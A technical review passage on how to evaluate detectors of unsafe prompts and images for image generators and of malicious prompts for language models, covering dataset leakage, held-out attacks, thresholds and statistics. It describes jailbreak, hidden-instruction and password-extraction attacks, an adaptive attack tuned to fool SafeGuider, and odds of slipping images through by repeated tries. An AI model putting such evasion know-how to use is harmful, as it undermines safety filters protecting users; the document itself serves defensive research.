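CSTI is a second detector trained without attack examples. At each step, the generator computes its response with and without the prompt, and CSTI classifies the difference between the two at steps 5, 10 and 15. Li and colleagues trained it separately for each generator and type of harm, on 144 plain examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones. Its results suggest that a detector can catch disguised prompts without training on any, although again there is no version trained with attack examples for comparison.

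IGD's fall from 94% to 37% on MMA-Diffusion may not show that it fails to carry over to newer generators, because the attack itself may have stopped working. The table counts all attack prompts, including any that produced harmless pictures. *InGuard* reports that on Z-Image-Turbo, a relative of Z-Image, only 11% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced a picture that a vision-language model judged risky. If the share is similar on Z-Image, most of the prompts that IGD let through produced harmless pictures, and so did most of those that CSTI stopped. Li and colleagues want to stop such attempts whether or not they succeed. That is a reasonable aim for a service, but counting failed attacks makes their figures a poor measure of how well either detector recognises unsafe images.

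Labelling each picture would avoid the problem. For Wukong, Liu and colleagues generated several pictures from each prompt and had vision-language models label every one. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also labels each generated picture, and applies that label to all the intermediate steps. With these labels, flagging an I2P prompt that produced a harmless picture counts as an error.

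## Testing a detector on attacks it has never seen

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested IGD on five attacks that they had kept out of its training, but the test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts. A detector can do well on such a test by telling the collections apart. A stricter test keeps whole collections out of training too. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far scores fall under that test for detectors of malicious text prompts sent to language models. The method carries over to images, but the numbers may not.

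### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, instructions hidden in emails and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday questions. Two of the password datasets use the same set-up, so Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17 datasets.

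The main detector runs the prompt through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and takes the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer at the end of the user's message. It uses a weighted sum of these numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum.

Fomin tested it in two main ways:

1. **Random split.** Shuffle all the prompts and divide them into five parts. Train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.
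2. **Leave-one-dataset-out.** For each dataset, train a detector on all the others and test it only on that one. With 17 datasets, this means training 17 detectors.

The detector's AUC was 0.996 on the random split and 0.912 with datasets left out, which means the share of malicious-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models in place of Llama, the AUC was at least 0.998 on the random split and between 0.829 and 0.920 with datasets left out.

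Six of the datasets come with their own official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one with and without its training portion:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
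| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The larger drops in accuracy are far too big to be explained by the two columns using different samples from each dataset, or by Deepset's official test having only 116 prompts. The drops also vary a lot between datasets, and a developer could not have predicted from the first column alone that accuracy would hold up on Safeguard but not on Jayavibhav.

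### What the name of the dataset gives away

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a prompt's label can often be inferred from its dataset. Suppose a detector could identify only which dataset a prompt came from, and scored the prompt by the share of that dataset that is malicious. Based on the published counts, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly on a random split and have an AUC of about 0.97, well above the real detector's 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets.

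Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset from the same 4,096 numbers, and it was right 89.1% of the time, so the information is there for a detector to use. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A version that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations in a form that is easier to interpret, was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also looked for individual features that depended on one dataset. If *w* is a feature's weight in the full detector and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after leaving out dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

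*r* = minᵢ ( *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w* ).

A feature that matters about equally whichever dataset is left out has an *r* near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an *r* below 0.5, meaning that each lost more than half its weight when a single dataset was left out. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the count would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the detector's AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these 14 caused the fall.

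Other causes are possible. Accuracy on Jayavibhav fell by 25 points, even though half of its prompts are malicious and recognising the dataset therefore doesn't help a detector predict the label. Jayavibhav may contain attacks that the other datasets lack, or its creators may have used a different definition of malicious. Leaving out a dataset also removes useful training examples along with any clue that the dataset's identity gives about the label. Some of the fall in AUC may also come from pooling, because the 0.912 was calculated from the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, which may not share a scale. Within single datasets that contain both labels, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

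Repairing the detector afterwards was difficult. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Another removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, with a rise of 21 points on one set of email attacks and a fall of 34 on a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, at least in this model. If image detectors are similar, it will be easier to use matched negatives to keep clues to the dataset out of the training data than to remove them later.

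### SafeGuider on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The prompt detector for image generators in *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) seems to lose much less performance on new attacks. Its data consisted of 9,275 harmless image captions, 8,585 unsafe requests in innocent-sounding words (a collection called META) and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, with about a fifth kept for testing and the rest used for training. The detector takes the 768 numbers that Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder produces for the marker at the end of the prompt, where information from the whole prompt collects. A three-layer network turns these numbers into a safety score, and a score of 0.5 or less counts as unsafe. SafeGuider then edits the flagged prompt until it should give a safe picture, but this section covers only the detection step.

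| Test prompts | Attack in training? | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | Yes | 2.05% |
| META, other harms | Yes | 1.34% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 1.12% |
| I2P, sexual | No | 5.48% |
| I2P, other harms | No | 1.40% |
| SneakyPrompt | No | 2.78% |
| P4D | No | 0.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | No | 0.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other harms | No | 0.01% |

(A rate of 0.01% would be one miss in 10,000. The other detectors' rates on the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts fit a set of 243, so the figure probably stands for no misses at all.)

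The detector did well on attacks it had not trained on, and Qi and colleagues did not adjust the threshold for each one. But every unfamiliar attack in the table is closely related to one in the training data. Qi and colleagues sort attacks into two families, those that substitute words and those that inject odd symbols, and the training data include one attack from each.

The test's harmless prompts are a bigger problem. SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.70% of captions from the collection it trained on and 0.15% of captions from COCO. Both sets are plain descriptions of pictures, so the test does not show how often SafeGuider flags harmless prompts written in the style of the unsafe ones. The results on I2P suggest that it may flag many of them. If Qi and colleagues used I2P's full mix of prompts, SafeGuider flagged about 98% of them, including at least 94% of those that Jin and colleagues'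 annotators considered harmless, though some of those do lead to harmful pictures. Testing SafeGuider on a few hundred harmless requests from ordinary users of image generators would show how much of the gap between 94% and 0.15% is due to style.

### When nearly every test prompt is unsafe

A held-out test can also mislead if nearly all its examples have the same label. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), another study of text, evaluated detectors of attacks on language models. It trained them on four collections and tested them on five others, which together had 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. A program that always answers "unsafe" would be right on 97% of these test prompts.

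The table compares that program with three of the detectors. The last two columns, and PromptGuard's accuracy, are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Mean of the two correct rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 97.0% | 0.985 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| PromptGuard | about 97% | 0.984 | 100 of 100 | about 50% |
| Mamba-130M | 96.3% | 0.981 | about 41 of 100 | about 78% |
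| LightGBM | 28.1% | 0.412 | about 3 of 100 | about 61% |

The program that doesn't use the prompt has the highest accuracy and F1, though Majhi and colleagues warn that F1 is not a sufficient measure here. The last column averages the share of malicious prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed, so a program that gives every prompt the same answer scores 50%. Mamba-130M, a small neural network, is clearly the best on that measure. But it flagged two in five harmless prompts, and because there were only 100 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 51%. All 100 came from one collection.

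On the same test set, a version of Google's Gemma-2B had an F1 of 0.795 when Majhi and colleagues trained it on the four other collections, and 0.997 when they trained it on a random mix of all nine. The mix probably included many of the test prompts. Mamba's result needs the same caution, because the same trained model was also tested on a random split of all nine collections. If it was trained on that split, the five test collections were not new to it.

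A detector is often confident that an unfamiliar attack is safe, so it doesn't refer the attack to a person or a slower model for a second look. Majhi and colleagues count 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks as confident misses by LightGBM, which judges prompts by their words and letter sequences. That count is somewhat too high, because their system referred 397 of these attacks to a second model, which caught them. This leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, or 60% of the attacks.

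### Four kinds of test image

Leaving out a dataset can show that a detector fails to carry over, but it doesn't show what the detector had learned instead, because datasets differ in content, style and attack all at once. With generated images, a developer can vary harm and attack separately:

| | Made with the attack | Made without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | In the usual training data | Usually missing |
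| **Harmless** | Usually missing | In the usual training data |

The usual data fill two of the four cells, and in those two cells harm and attack always go together. A detector that recognises harm and a detector that recognises attack residue will therefore get the same score. Here is an invented example with three detectors, showing the share of images that each one flags:

| Images | Recognises harm | Recognises residue | Uses both |
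|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with attack | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless, without attack | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful, without attack | 90% | 5% | 62% |
| Harmless, with attack | 5% | 90% | 35% |

In the first two rows, nobody could tell the detectors apart. The last two rows separate them at once.

Most real detectors will probably look like the third. Two averages measure how much it relies on harm and on the attack. Harm raises its flag rate by 55 points among images with the attack (90 − 35) and by 57 among images without it (62 − 5), an average of 56. The attack raises the rate by 28 points among harmful images (90 − 62) and by 30 among harmless ones (35 − 5), an average of 29. A perfect detector of harm would average 100 for harm and 0 for the attack. With 200 images in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on either average is about 5 points.

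The matched negatives, which are harmless images made with the attack, take some care to make. A pixel-side attack typically changes an image until the filter passes it. A harmless image passes from the start, so the developer has to apply the changes anyway, or the attack would stop immediately and leave no residue. With a prompt-side attack, a harmless request in disguised wording may still produce a harmful picture, so a judge has to check the images in every cell, preferably without knowing which cell they come from.

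The filter can also bias the comparison between harmful images with the attack and those without it. If only the images with the attack had to get past a filter, they may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the attack. Where the attack changes pixels, the developer can remove this difference by testing the detector on the same pictures before and after the change.

The four cells are just as useful with a held-out attack. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors of altered images also work on new attacks that leave similar traces, so a high score on a new attack can still come from those traces. Suppose a detector flags 85% of the harmful images from an attack it has never trained on, but also 80% of the harmless images from the same attack. It has mostly learned to recognise a kind of alteration that this attack shares with the one it trained on.

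### A protocol for images

None of the published tests described so far keeps out of training everything that could reveal the answer. To test a detector trained on images that got past a filter, the developer would need to hold out four things.

1. **The attack family.** Attacks that work in the same way should all go on the same side of the split. Fomin had two collections of plain harmful requests. Leaving out one at a time gave 71.1% accuracy on them, and leaving out the whole category gave 44.6%.
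2. **The generator.** Otherwise the detector can rely on a generator's style, as the make-up of NSFWCorpus allows. The test needs harmful and harmless images from the same new generator.
3. **The source requests.** If a request produces a training image, then every other image from that request, plain or disguised, belongs in training too. A detector might otherwise recognise the scene.
4. **The judge.** People, or a model that took no part in labelling the training data, should label the test images under the same written policy.

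It helps to hold out each factor, such as the attack or the generator, on its own before holding them all out together. If a detector catches 90% of harmful images on a random split, 85% with a new attack and 60% with a new generator, it needs images from more generators, and adding images from further attacks on the old one will help little. This requires more training runs. Six attack families and four generators make 24 combinations, which is practical for a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

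The developer should also choose the threshold before seeing any test results. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so choosing one for each dataset after testing would have hidden a large part of the problem. One approach is to collect a separate set of harmless images and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. A hundred images are too few, because the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores. With 10,000, the margin of error on the 1% is about 0.2 percentage points. The developer then measures the false positive rate again on the harmless test images, since a new generator may well change it.

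Detectors need to be compared at the same false positive rate, and the choice of rate can change which one catches more attacks. At a rate of 3.0%, Fomin's detector caught 55.6% of the attempts to talk a model out of its rules, against 28.9% for Llama Guard. At 0.4%, it caught only 20.4%, against 48.5% for PromptGuard 2. Qi and colleagues compared detectors for image generators without fixing this rate. One text classifier in their comparison missed just 1.65% of the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts but also refused 35% of ordinary COCO captions.

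An evaluation should report the detector's result on each attack separately and identify the worst. If a detector catches 98%, 97%, 96%, 95% and 40% of the images from five attacks, the average is 85%, but an attacker can choose the fifth attack every time. The worst result is partly due to chance, though. With ten attacks, 100 images from each and a true detection rate of 90% on all of them, the lowest measured rate would be about 85% on average. Testing the detector again on new images from the worst attack would show how much of the shortfall was due to chance.

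Every rate also needs an interval, above all when the detector misses nothing. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A detector that misses none of 100 images could therefore still have a miss rate of about 3%, and one that misses none of 243 Ring-A-Bell prompts could have a rate of about 1.2%. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent images without a miss. If the 100 images came from ten requests, and images from the same request always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be ten and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 26%.

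### Attackers who study the detector

The people who designed a held-out attack had never seen the detector, so the test measures how well the detector's training transfers to attacks made for another purpose. An attacker who can study the detector will look for its weaknesses. Fomin also makes this distinction, citing work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, those designed against a specific defence, got past 12 recent defences for language models.

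Let *m*(*a*) be the detector's miss rate on attack *a*, counting only images that are still harmful. A held-out test estimates *m* for one attack, *h*. An attacker who can choose from a set *A* that includes *h* achieves

max *m*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*, which is at least *m*(*h*).

Testing a detector on a held-out attack can prove that it has a weakness, but can't put an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. In Qu and colleagues' tests, for example, conventional image detectors withstood random pixel changes but almost never withstood changes computed to fool them.

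| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Something separates the safe and unsafe examples in this collection | Whether that is harm |
| Held-out attack | The detector catches this attack without training on it | Whether it recognises harm or shared residue |
| Four cells | The verdict follows harm, for this attack and generator | Other attacks and generators |
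| Adaptive attack | This search, with this much effort, found few ways through | A better or longer search |

Qi and colleagues ran tests up to and including the one in the last row. They started from the P4D prompts and adapted an existing attack to seek both a harmful picture and a safe score from SafeGuider, with an adjustable balance between the two. When the search optimised only for the score, 7.34% of the prompts got past the detector, but only about 13% of those produced a picture that NudeNet classified as nudity, so the attack succeeded on about 1% of prompts. The attack succeeded most often, on 1.84% of prompts, when the two aims had equal weight. Without adaptation, the success rate was 0.46%.

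This supports their explanation that the two aims conflict, because wording that looks safe to the text encoder also steers the generator towards a safe picture. But the test is small. The published rates fit a set of 218 prompts, so adaptation raised successes from one to about four, and the confidence interval around 1.84% runs from about 0.5% to 4.6%. NudeNet also misses some nudity, which would make the rates too low. The test used only one attack method, so a different search might do better.

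An attacker who learns nothing about the detector can still get a harmful image through by trying repeatedly. If the detector misses 1% of harmful images and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 63%. Suspending an account after five flagged images would cut that chance to about 5% per account without changing the detector.
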